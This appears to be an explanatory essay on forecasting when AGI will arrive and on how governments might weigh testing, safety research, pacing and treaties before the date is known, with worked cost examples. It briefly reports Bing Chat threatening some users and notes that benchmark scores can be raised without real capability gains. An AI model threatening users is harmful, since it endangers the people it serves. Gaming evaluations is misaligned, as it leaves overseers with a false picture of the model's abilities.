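# Preparing for AGI without knowing when it will arrive: mandatory safety testing, safety research funding and international coordination

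## What AGI means and why forecasts of its arrival disagree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. OpenAI names AGI in its mission statement, and the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, expecting something like it. Nobody knows when it will arrive, and forecasts range from "it is already here" to the next century. Laws, research programmes and treaties take years to develop, so governments and developers have to choose what to do before they know the date.

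A forecast of that date is a *timeline*, and a careful one spreads probability over many years. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in floating-point operations (FLOP), for example 10^26 FLOP. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, whether or not the model is later released. It matters because the first AGI will probably exist inside the company that built it before anyone outside can use it.

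### How forecasters arrive at a date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the methods behind published forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Forecasters survey experts, pool bets, model computing power or extend trends. None of these methods has a track record on AGI itself.

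*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some forecast when *high-level machine intelligence* would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast *full automation of labour*, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. For full automation of labour, the 50% date was 2116, down from 2164.

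Those answers are now three years old, and they also show the chief weakness of surveys, sensitivity to wording. The two milestones are almost seventy years apart, although they should fall close together because jobs consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. The form of the question also mattered, since respondents who named the year in which they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

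Prediction markets and forecasting platforms pool many people's guesses and reward accuracy with money or points. In 2020, the median forecast date for AGI on the platform Metaculus was about 2070. By early 2026 it was about 2033, and forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Platforms have to set criteria that somebody can check, and these tend to be easier to meet than AGI in the full sense, which makes the forecast dates earlier. Forecasters who do well on questions that close within a year may also not do well at predicting an unprecedented event.

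Compute-based models start from an anchor, usually an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and project when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. They assume that this much compute would lead to AGI. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, the most influential of them, gave a median around 2050; later analyses with updated trends give dates around 2030. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. Training compute for frontier models has grown at least fourfold a year, and at that rate each factor of ten in the anchor moves the date by about 1.7 years (log 10 / log 4). If growth slows, the same factor of ten moves the date much further, so modest changes in the inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

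Forecasts that extrapolate trends rely more directly on measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length (in time a skilled person would need) of software tasks that AI agents complete with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025 this *time horizon* doubled about every seven months, and in late 2025 it was nearly five hours for a leading model. At that rate, three more doublings would take 21 months and bring it to a 40-hour working week in the second half of 2027, or sooner if the recent acceleration continues. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader range of work, using more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI performance on text-based job tasks. It projects that if recent trends persist, frontier models will complete most such tasks with 88–97% success by 2030, though only at "minimally sufficient" quality.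 Extrapolation cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and developers who train towards a benchmark can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure.

Short-range forecasts can already be checked, and most recent ones have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters (people with exceptional records in general forecasting) underestimated progress most, AI researchers underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. However, Epoch AI's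 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. Benchmarks cover much less than an economy's worth of work, but the overall tendency to underestimate progress is still a reason to suspect that the dates in the long-range surveys are too late.

### The spread of views in 2026

The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026. Its strict definition requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens,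 the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065; superforecasters said 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 moves the experts' even-odds date from 2050 to roughly 2057, by simple interpolation.

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner, partly because people who think it is far off seldom make a career of preparing for it. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 attendees of a private summit in February 2026, the median date was 2033 for AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Several respondents said they gave later dates because this definition includes physical jobs. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed forecasts and technical constraints and concluded that systems that match people at most economically useful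 cognitive work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

The heads of AI laboratories give the shortest timelines. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that Hassabis, of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes to test for it by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has for years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50%, but he means a "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Both men are well informed, but companies like theirs gain investment and staff when others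 believe such forecasts.

Other researchers expect AGI to take longer. Ege Erdil has argued that it is several decades away, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it "a decade away" in late 2025, as Sarma and colleagues note. Karpathy's estimate is still well before the medians of 2047 and 2050 in the large surveys.

### Disagreement about words

These forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive by 2028 and the full automation of labour decades later, and neither Legg nor the surveyed researchers would be wrong. Even the same term can be defined differently. Sarma and colleagues at one point follow an older survey in defining high-level machine intelligence as systems that match an ordinary person in most occupations, a far lower bar than Grace and colleagues set.

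Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters conflate: a capability first exists, companies build it into widely used products, and its effects show up in productivity, employment or military power. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The distinction matters for policy because a model that can help its user attack computer networks is dangerous from the day it exists, while retraining programmes can wait for signs of change in the labour market.

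### Disagreement about facts

Different definitions of AGI explain only part of the disagreement between forecasts. People with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

They differ over whether current methods are enough. Each doubling of training compute cuts a model's error by about the same fraction, a power law that has held over several orders of magnitude. Optimists see no reason for it to stop and take the breadth of what the models have learned as a sign that they are acquiring general ability. Critics such as Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, reply that language models have no working model of the world and cannot plan, so more compute improves the wrong kind of performance. Good training text is also finite, and one estimate is that developers will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032. Results from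 2026 favour the optimists. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar environments without instructions. This score and the results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the view that such models only recombine what they have seen, but they are weaker evidence of how well models handle work with vague goals and slow feedback.

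A second dispute is over how quickly AI could speed up AI research. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and years of progress might fit into months. Some expect this acceleration to be gradual and visible to outsiders. Others expect it to become explosive inside a laboratory before its effects show in the wider economy, and still others expect chips, data and slow experiments to hold it back for a decade or more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but academics doubted explosive growth more than staff at frontier laboratories did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites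 a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that progress equal to that of 2018–2024 would soon take place in only two years.

It is also unclear how fast AGI would spread through the economy. Factories took two to four decades to turn electric power into higher productivity, because they had to reorganise around it. AGI might spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own installation. The evidence so far is mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools worked 19% more slowly but believed they were 20% faster, though those tools are now long out of date. Todd reports that workers were using AI on 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. Yet in October 2026 he still saw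 no large effect on output or employment.

### Why the dispute may last until AGI is close or already here

The evidence that would settle these questions either arrives late or stays private. Sarma and colleagues expect the most informative results on whether current methods suffice to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, so those results will arrive only once the systems have been built. The best data on how much AI has sped up AI research are in the laboratories' private productivity records. How fast AGI would spread may remain unclear until people try to use systems far more capable than today's under real regulations, budgets and habits.

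Progress towards AGI is also hard to measure. Scores on public benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. They also depend on how the test is set up. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but 99.9% when the testers used software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Abilities also remain uneven, so a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields may be very near AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

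People might still disagree about whether AGI has arrived even after it does. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society found that neither had named a definition or a test. A law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have no agreed starting date. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures at once, because planning for early arrival may prove premature and waiting for certainty may leave no time to act.

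Governments and developers have four main possible responses. Compulsory testing would make developers submit frontier models for evaluation, usually before release. The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also evaluates models. Funding for safety research would pay for work on methods to understand and control advanced systems. Many of these methods need years of work before anyone can rely on them. Pacing means slowing some steps of AI development, without stopping it, so that safeguards can catch up. International agreements would hold rival countries to common limits, provided each can check that the others comply.

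## The case for and against acting before the date is known

Compulsory testing, safety research, pacing and international agreements all take years to set up, and all would be easier to design if people knew more about AGI. David Collingridge described the same problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the *dilemma of control*. In a technology's early years, people can change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, change is slow and expensive.

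*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour around it and groups with an interest in keeping it obstruct limits. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of AI chatbots, which may be impossible to withdraw from secondary schools once they are widely used there, even if they clearly harm learning. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly.

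Acting early on AI risks means relying on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may mean acting too late. This problem is known as the *evidence dilemma*, and it matters most for harms so large that waiting to observe one first would be unacceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that Google DeepMind prepares safeguards before dangerous capabilities exist, but only where it can foresee how those capabilities might arise, and leaves more speculative risks to later research. This approach assumes that general capabilities will not jump unless compute and research effort do. Even gradual progress could leave little time, because if AI speeds up AI research, many small steps could happen within a few months, and governments rarely pass laws that quickly.

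### The argument from unequal costs

A common argument for acting early is that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues compare the two mistakes. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and some of the harm may be irreparable. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid for testing laboratories, monitoring and trained staff earlier than necessary, but could use much of this anyway.

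Governments also cannot always make up for a late start by acting faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the Food and Drug Administration has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Some measures may be feasible only before AI greatly speeds up research. One example is an agreement to share power after AGI, which a country or company that is already far ahead has little reason to sign.

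The case against is that early rules also have drawbacks that are hard to see. Compliance is a heavier burden for a start-up than for an established company, so rules can protect incumbents. Barriers to open-source development can concentrate power in a few laboratories, and limits on current AI tools can hamper the people who use them for defence. Nobody can count the projects that researchers never began, but economists have sometimes measured a close substitute. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, mentions the parallel with nuclear power, where heavy regulation arguably deprived the world of a great deal of cheap, clean energy.

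The unequal-costs argument can also justify too much. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems worth almost any expense. The argument assumes that early preparation is cheap, which is reasonable for a testing laboratory but not for a ban on large training runs. Whether acting early is worthwhile therefore depends on the measure.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a measure that takes L years to build (its *lead time*). It can start now, or wait w years and then decide. If AGI arrives before year L, the measure is too late either way. If AGI arrives after year L + w, the measure can be ready either way. Starting now changes the outcome only if AGI arrives between those two dates. The expected gain from starting now is therefore

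p × s × H

where p is the probability that AGI arrives between year L and year L + w, s is the share of the harm that the measure prevents, and H is the expected harm without it, averaged over all cases, including those in which AGI does no harm. The expected extra cost of starting now is

K × [1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^w]

where K is the full cost of the measure, including its side effects, q is the chance that waiting would show it to be unnecessary, and r is the interest rate. A government that starts now pays K for certain. A government that waits pays later, and only with probability 1 − q.

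As an illustration, suppose the measure takes four years to build, costs $10 billion and, if ready in time, prevents 5% of an expected $500 billion in harm, or $25 billion. Suppose also that the alternative is to wait five years, with a 40% chance that waiting shows the measure to be unnecessary. At a 4% interest rate, starting now costs $5.1 billion more than waiting, so it pays if p is above about 20%.

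The value of p depends on the timeline. For simplicity, the table is based on a constant chance that AGI arrives in any given year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/m), where m is the median number of years until it arrives.

**Chance that AGI arrives in the window where starting now, not in five years, matters (illustrative)**

| Median arrival of AGI | Measure takes 1 year | Measure takes 4 years | Measure takes 8 years |
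|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years from now | 58% | 21% | 5% |
| 7 years from now | 35% | 26% | 18% |
| 20 years from now | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| 30 years from now | 11% | 10% | 9% |

A median of two years matches the shortest forecasts from AI laboratory leaders, seven years roughly matches Metaculus, and 20 to 30 years matches the large expert surveys. For the four-year measure, starting now is clearly worthwhile if the median is seven years away, barely worthwhile at two years, and not worthwhile at 20 or 30.

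Very short timelines therefore lower the value of slow measures. For the eight-year measure, p is only 5% if the median is two years away, lower than if the median is 30 years away, because AGI would probably arrive before the measure was ready. Sarma and colleagues accept that many institutional preparations would not mature in time on the shortest timelines, and call this a reason for urgency. In the example, it is a reason for urgency only for measures that can be finished in time. Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own research. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that developers can quickly add to their current training methods.

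The answer also depends on what the government would learn by waiting. If it would learn nothing useful in five years, so that q is zero, starting now costs only the interest, about $1.8 billion, and is worthwhile whenever p is above 7%. That is true in every case in the table except the eight-year measure with a median two years away. But waiting might lead to a better measure, and if one designed five years from now would prevent 7% of the harm instead of 5%, waiting becomes the better choice even with a median of seven years. Starting now can become the better choice again if the government can cheaply upgrade the early version later, which is a practical reason to follow Collingridge's advice.

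The example also shows how the unequal-costs argument can justify almost any spending. If the expected harm is $50 trillion instead of $500 billion, a measure that costs $1 trillion passes the same test. The doubtful number is usually s, the share of the harm that the measure would prevent. All measures together cannot prevent more than the whole harm, so if the shares their supporters promise add up to more than 100%, some of those shares are too high. An expensive measure also has to do better than other uses of the same money.

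### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

*Option value* is economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It arises when people expect to learn something and cannot fully undo what they have done. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that irreversibility can favour either waiting or acting. If a government makes power companies install scrubbers, nobody can get that money back. This is a reason to wait, but pollution that stays in the environment for decades is also hard to undo, which favours acting at once.

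Pindyck gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and ends the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton that remains in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The pollutant decays by 2% a year and the interest rate is 4%. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours the policy, because it prevents $2.5 billion of damage. But waiting ten years, and then adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is better by $87 million. If the pollutant persists longer, decaying by only 1% a year, adopting the policy now is better than waiting by $162 million.

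More uncertainty about the damage strengthens the case for waiting. If the damage will change to either $0 or $40, waiting is better by $506 million, even though the average is the same. This is because the government saves the $2 billion if the damage turns out to be low, and still adopts the policy, ten years late, if it turns out to be high.

In Pindyck's example, ten more years of pollution cause harm, but ending emissions after that still prevents all the damage that further emissions would have done. With AGI, there may be no later chance to introduce a safeguard that is not ready when it arrives. If so, uncertainty is a much weaker reason to wait.

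When a choice about AI is hard to reverse, waiting keeps other options open. This option value is a reason for a government to delay a rule that would force companies into large, unrecoverable investments, and equally for a company to delay deploying a system it could not withdraw.

### Whether society learns by waiting or by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman model the second kind of delay in an economy where each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology leads to a disaster, every sector that uses it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. At first nobody knows whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely.

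Their numerical version assumes a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% chance falls to about 8%. A sector should adopt the technology when the extra output outweighs the risk of being stuck with the damage. In the first year, that risk is 0.5%, which is the 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, times a 5% yearly chance of the disaster happening, times a 50% chance that the sector cannot switch back. It is best to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, add others slowly, and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

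If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result depends heavily on the model's 4% discount rate, because damage that grows almost that fast hardly shrinks in present value. By the model's formula, the most vulnerable sector would lose the equivalent of about 336 years of its initial output from being stuck with the technology at 2.6% growth, and 2,050 years at 3.8%. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

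Private companies bear only part of the damage a new technology causes, so they adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector would correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still reduce the problem by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

The case for delay depends on people learning about the danger simply as time passes. Gans finds that if harms come to light only when people use AI, learning generally favours faster adoption. Suppose that using AI for one period brings a benefit of 1, but does damage of 4 if it is harmful. If nobody learns anything, using it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 25%. If people can try it for one period and stop once they find it harmful, and they value the next period at 90% of the present one, using it is worthwhile up to a chance of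 about 39%. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic government should go more slowly than it otherwise would, while a pessimistic one may do best to allow a small trial.

Each assumption fits some of the risks. Before releasing a model, a laboratory can test whether the model would help someone design a pathogen. The effect of chatbots on students' motivation over several years is much harder to test in a laboratory, and Gans uses education as an example of this difficulty. Evidence that delay is sensible in one area is therefore little reason to think it is sensible in another.

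Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, the policy with the best worst-case result is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator resets as new information arrives. They find that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. But nobody could be sure of that in 2023, and a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that delay is valuable only if safety research turns the extra time into protection.

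### How much evidence to demand

The choice between acting and waiting has become a dispute about evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, and also called for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting.

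In the worked example, a high standard makes sense for an expensive measure if AGI is probably decades away and waiting will bring good evidence. It is a mistake if AGI may be seven years away or if waiting will teach little.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence can stop governments from collecting it. The evidence governments receive is already skewed because developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, the company patched the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many have taken money from the companies that new rules would affect. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

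They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for delay, and report that five of the 17 people in Bommasani's group had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. These are reasons to read such proposals carefully, but they do not show that the proposals are wrong. Doctors had strong evidence against smoking by the mid-1960s, while much of the evidence about AGI does not exist yet.

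Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures, mostly of this kind. For example, developers would register frontier models with the government and report their risk assessments and any serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

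Requiring written records matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies about engineers who describe a possible design fault in an email, since an opposing lawyer can later use it in court. If every developer has to document its risks, leaving them unrecorded is no longer the safer choice.

The worked example supports the cheaper measures on this list. Suppose a register of frontier models costs $100 million and prevents only 0.5% of the harm. Starting now is worth the cost if p is above 2%, as it is throughout the table. A register would also make waiting more useful, because the government would know about models that companies use only internally. Independent risk assessments cost more and need a more careful justification.

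Casper and colleagues acknowledge that process rules can lead to stricter ones, but argue that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is too optimistic, since agencies also expand for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Still, the risk of stricter rules is a weak reason to go without a register.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to calculations like these. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. But a government still has to choose between acting and waiting. In the main example, waiting is right only if p is below 20%, so a government that waits is acting as if p were below 20%, even if it never estimates p.

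In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, for example by strengthening cyberdefences. They oppose trying to prevent a dangerous superintelligence by restricting who can have powerful models. They think such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and, if AI turns out to be a normal technology, leave society worse off.

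If they are right, the deadline in the worked example, that safeguards must be ready when AGI arrives, is wrong. If most of the harm comes only as organisations adopt AI over several decades, a safeguard that is ready ten years after AGI can still prevent much of it, and waiting does less harm. Resilience also has some value without AGI, since criminals already attack hospital networks.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard it is to do harm with a capable model. Sarma and colleagues, citing the essay, say that practical obstacles may make a new capability less helpful to attackers than tests suggest. They still want governments to evaluate dangerous capabilities before deployment, because a few people might misuse a model long before most companies have adopted it. Building resilience against such misuse can be slow. Replacing outdated software across a country's hospitals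 could take eight years, so if AGI is two years away, most of that work will come too late.

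## Choosing measures that are worth having whether AGI is near or far

A government that cannot tell whether AGI is two years away or thirty can still compare measures by how long they take to set up, how much they would cost if AGI came late, and how easily a later government could undo them.

Lead times vary because writing a law is quicker than building an institution. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. The law, which requires frontier developers to disclose safety information and report serious incidents, took effect about three months later. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026) reports. It takes effect in January 2027. An agency that can test frontier models takes years to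 build because it has to recruit scarce experts and arrange secure access to the models.

The deadline for preparations may be somewhat later than the arrival of AGI. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under uncertainty, places it at the point where AI changes the world dramatically, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable. Plans that produce results only after that point are likely to be disrupted by the change. Safeguards against misuse are needed sooner.

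If AGI comes late, a measure that required little money or work will have wasted little. *Radical Optionality* describes a reporting rule, proposed by the US government under President Biden, that would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. This description leaves out the work behind the emails, but even that is small for companies that spend billions on training. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and leaving room to experiment. A ban on releases is a far greater burden, because customers lose the use of better models for as long as it lasts.

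A statute can become hard to repeal once companies have built their business around it and an agency has grown up to defend it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that early rules will lock governments into a bad course. As Robert Wiblin summarises the argument, governments might tackle the wrong problem, use the wrong tools (such as rules for models when rules for companies would work better), or give the job to institutions that AI companies control.

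### RAND's division and how common measures fit it

Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. *Robust-across-scenarios* investments are worth making whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods nobody uses today. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends, and forums where countries can coordinate. *Timeline-contingent* strategies make sense only if AGI is near, such as strict safety requirements in the next few years, or only if it is far, such as waiting to see how AI affects jobs. Sarma and colleagues ask governments to state their assumptions about timing openly and to reassess them as evidence comes in.

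Many policies combine work that should start early with decisions that can wait. A government can wait for job losses before it pays extra unemployment benefits, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the systems for paying them take years of legislation and administration to build. It makes sense to build the payment system early and decide on the payments later.

**How six measures compare (rough estimates for a government starting now)**

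| Measure | Lead time | Cost if AGI comes late | How easy to undo | Worth having if AGI is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing capacity | 2–5 years | Low; also useful for today's models | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Near or far |
| Reporting duties | 3 months to 2 years | Low | Easy, except that published secrets stay public | Near or far |
| Release bans | Months to pass; years if no agency can test models | High | Easy at first, harder once agencies and companies adapt | Near |
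| Research grants | 1–6 years | Low to moderate | Easy to stop; research teams disperse | Near or far, depending on the project |
| Whistleblower protection | Up to 2 years | Very low | Easy | Near or far |
| Treaties | 2–10 years | Low for sharing information, high for strict limits | Hard | Far, unless talks have already begun |

Release bans take longer to implement than they seem to, because regulators first need the testing capacity to tell which models to ban. Without it, they have to ban too many or too few. Research grants vary in how soon they produce results. Improving an existing monitoring tool may take a year, while training a new researcher takes five or six. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the similar example of outreach to students, which is worth much less if AI transforms the world in 2027 than if it does so in 2035 or 2045.

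Calling a testing agency "robust across scenarios" slightly overstates the case, because it may not be ready if AGI arrives very soon. It is still a good investment, because the government loses little if the agency comes too late or too early.

### Bets that pay off only if AGI is near

Measures that are useful on any timeline may also be too weak if AGI arrives soon. In the March 2025 newsletter *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, listed four "no regret" actions that are useful whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040: building up independent evaluators, monitoring AI's effects on the economy, investing in chips and electricity, and improving security at AI laboratories (Clark, 2025). But he was increasingly worried that powerful systems might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought these actions would then "almost certainly" not be enough.

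He expects people to regret the stronger actions on his list if AGI comes late. Extreme security would make laboratories unpleasant to work in and slow their research. Compulsory outside testing before release would add cost and delay. Dramatic public warnings about misuse could persuade politicians, but they might also give criminals ideas, and if the danger did not appear, people might ignore the next warning. Clark also feared a backlash, and saw the fight over California's SB 1047 as a preview of one.

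Clark does not reject the stronger actions, though some readers took his remarks as an argument against regulation. He calls the choice hard, with no obvious answer. His company would have to pay for compulsory testing, which is a reason to check his description of it as "extremely costly". Companies that already submit models to outside testers would pay little more if testing became mandatory. The larger costs would come from waiting for results and from a power to block the release.

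Clark's list also leaves out the regret of having done nothing if AGI comes early. A government can limit the loss from acting. Suppose compulsory testing costs $1 billion a year and turns out to be unnecessary because AGI is 25 years away. A permanent rule would waste $25 billion by then, while a rule that expires after five years would waste $5 billion. An expiry date would not prevent the backlash, though, and a rule that people remember as pointless can make the next one harder to pass.

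### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose *radical optionality*, a strategy in which governments hold off on strong measures now, to avoid overregulating, but build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary.

*Radical Optionality*, an essay published in April 2026, makes four assumptions. The first is that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The second is that its capabilities, benefits and risks, and the best way to govern it, are profoundly uncertain. The third is that a technology with such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and the fourth is that the institutions for that oversight take years to build. A preview version of the essay listed a fifth assumption,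 that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks, especially under sensible governance.

The fifth assumption still matters despite its removal. The other four support building capacity, but they do not show that governments should hold back from stricter rules in the meantime. For that, Winter and Bullock still rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run. Someone who doubts that this holds for AGI can accept all four published assumptions and still want strict rules now.

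Most of their recommendations are about information. Developers would publish some facts about their safety practices for academics and others to examine, and send more sensitive facts to a government office. Independent auditors would later check whether each company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Federal law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if their employer has broken no law. The essay's example of such a danger is the release, without warning, of a model similar to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. Such a release would probably have been legal.

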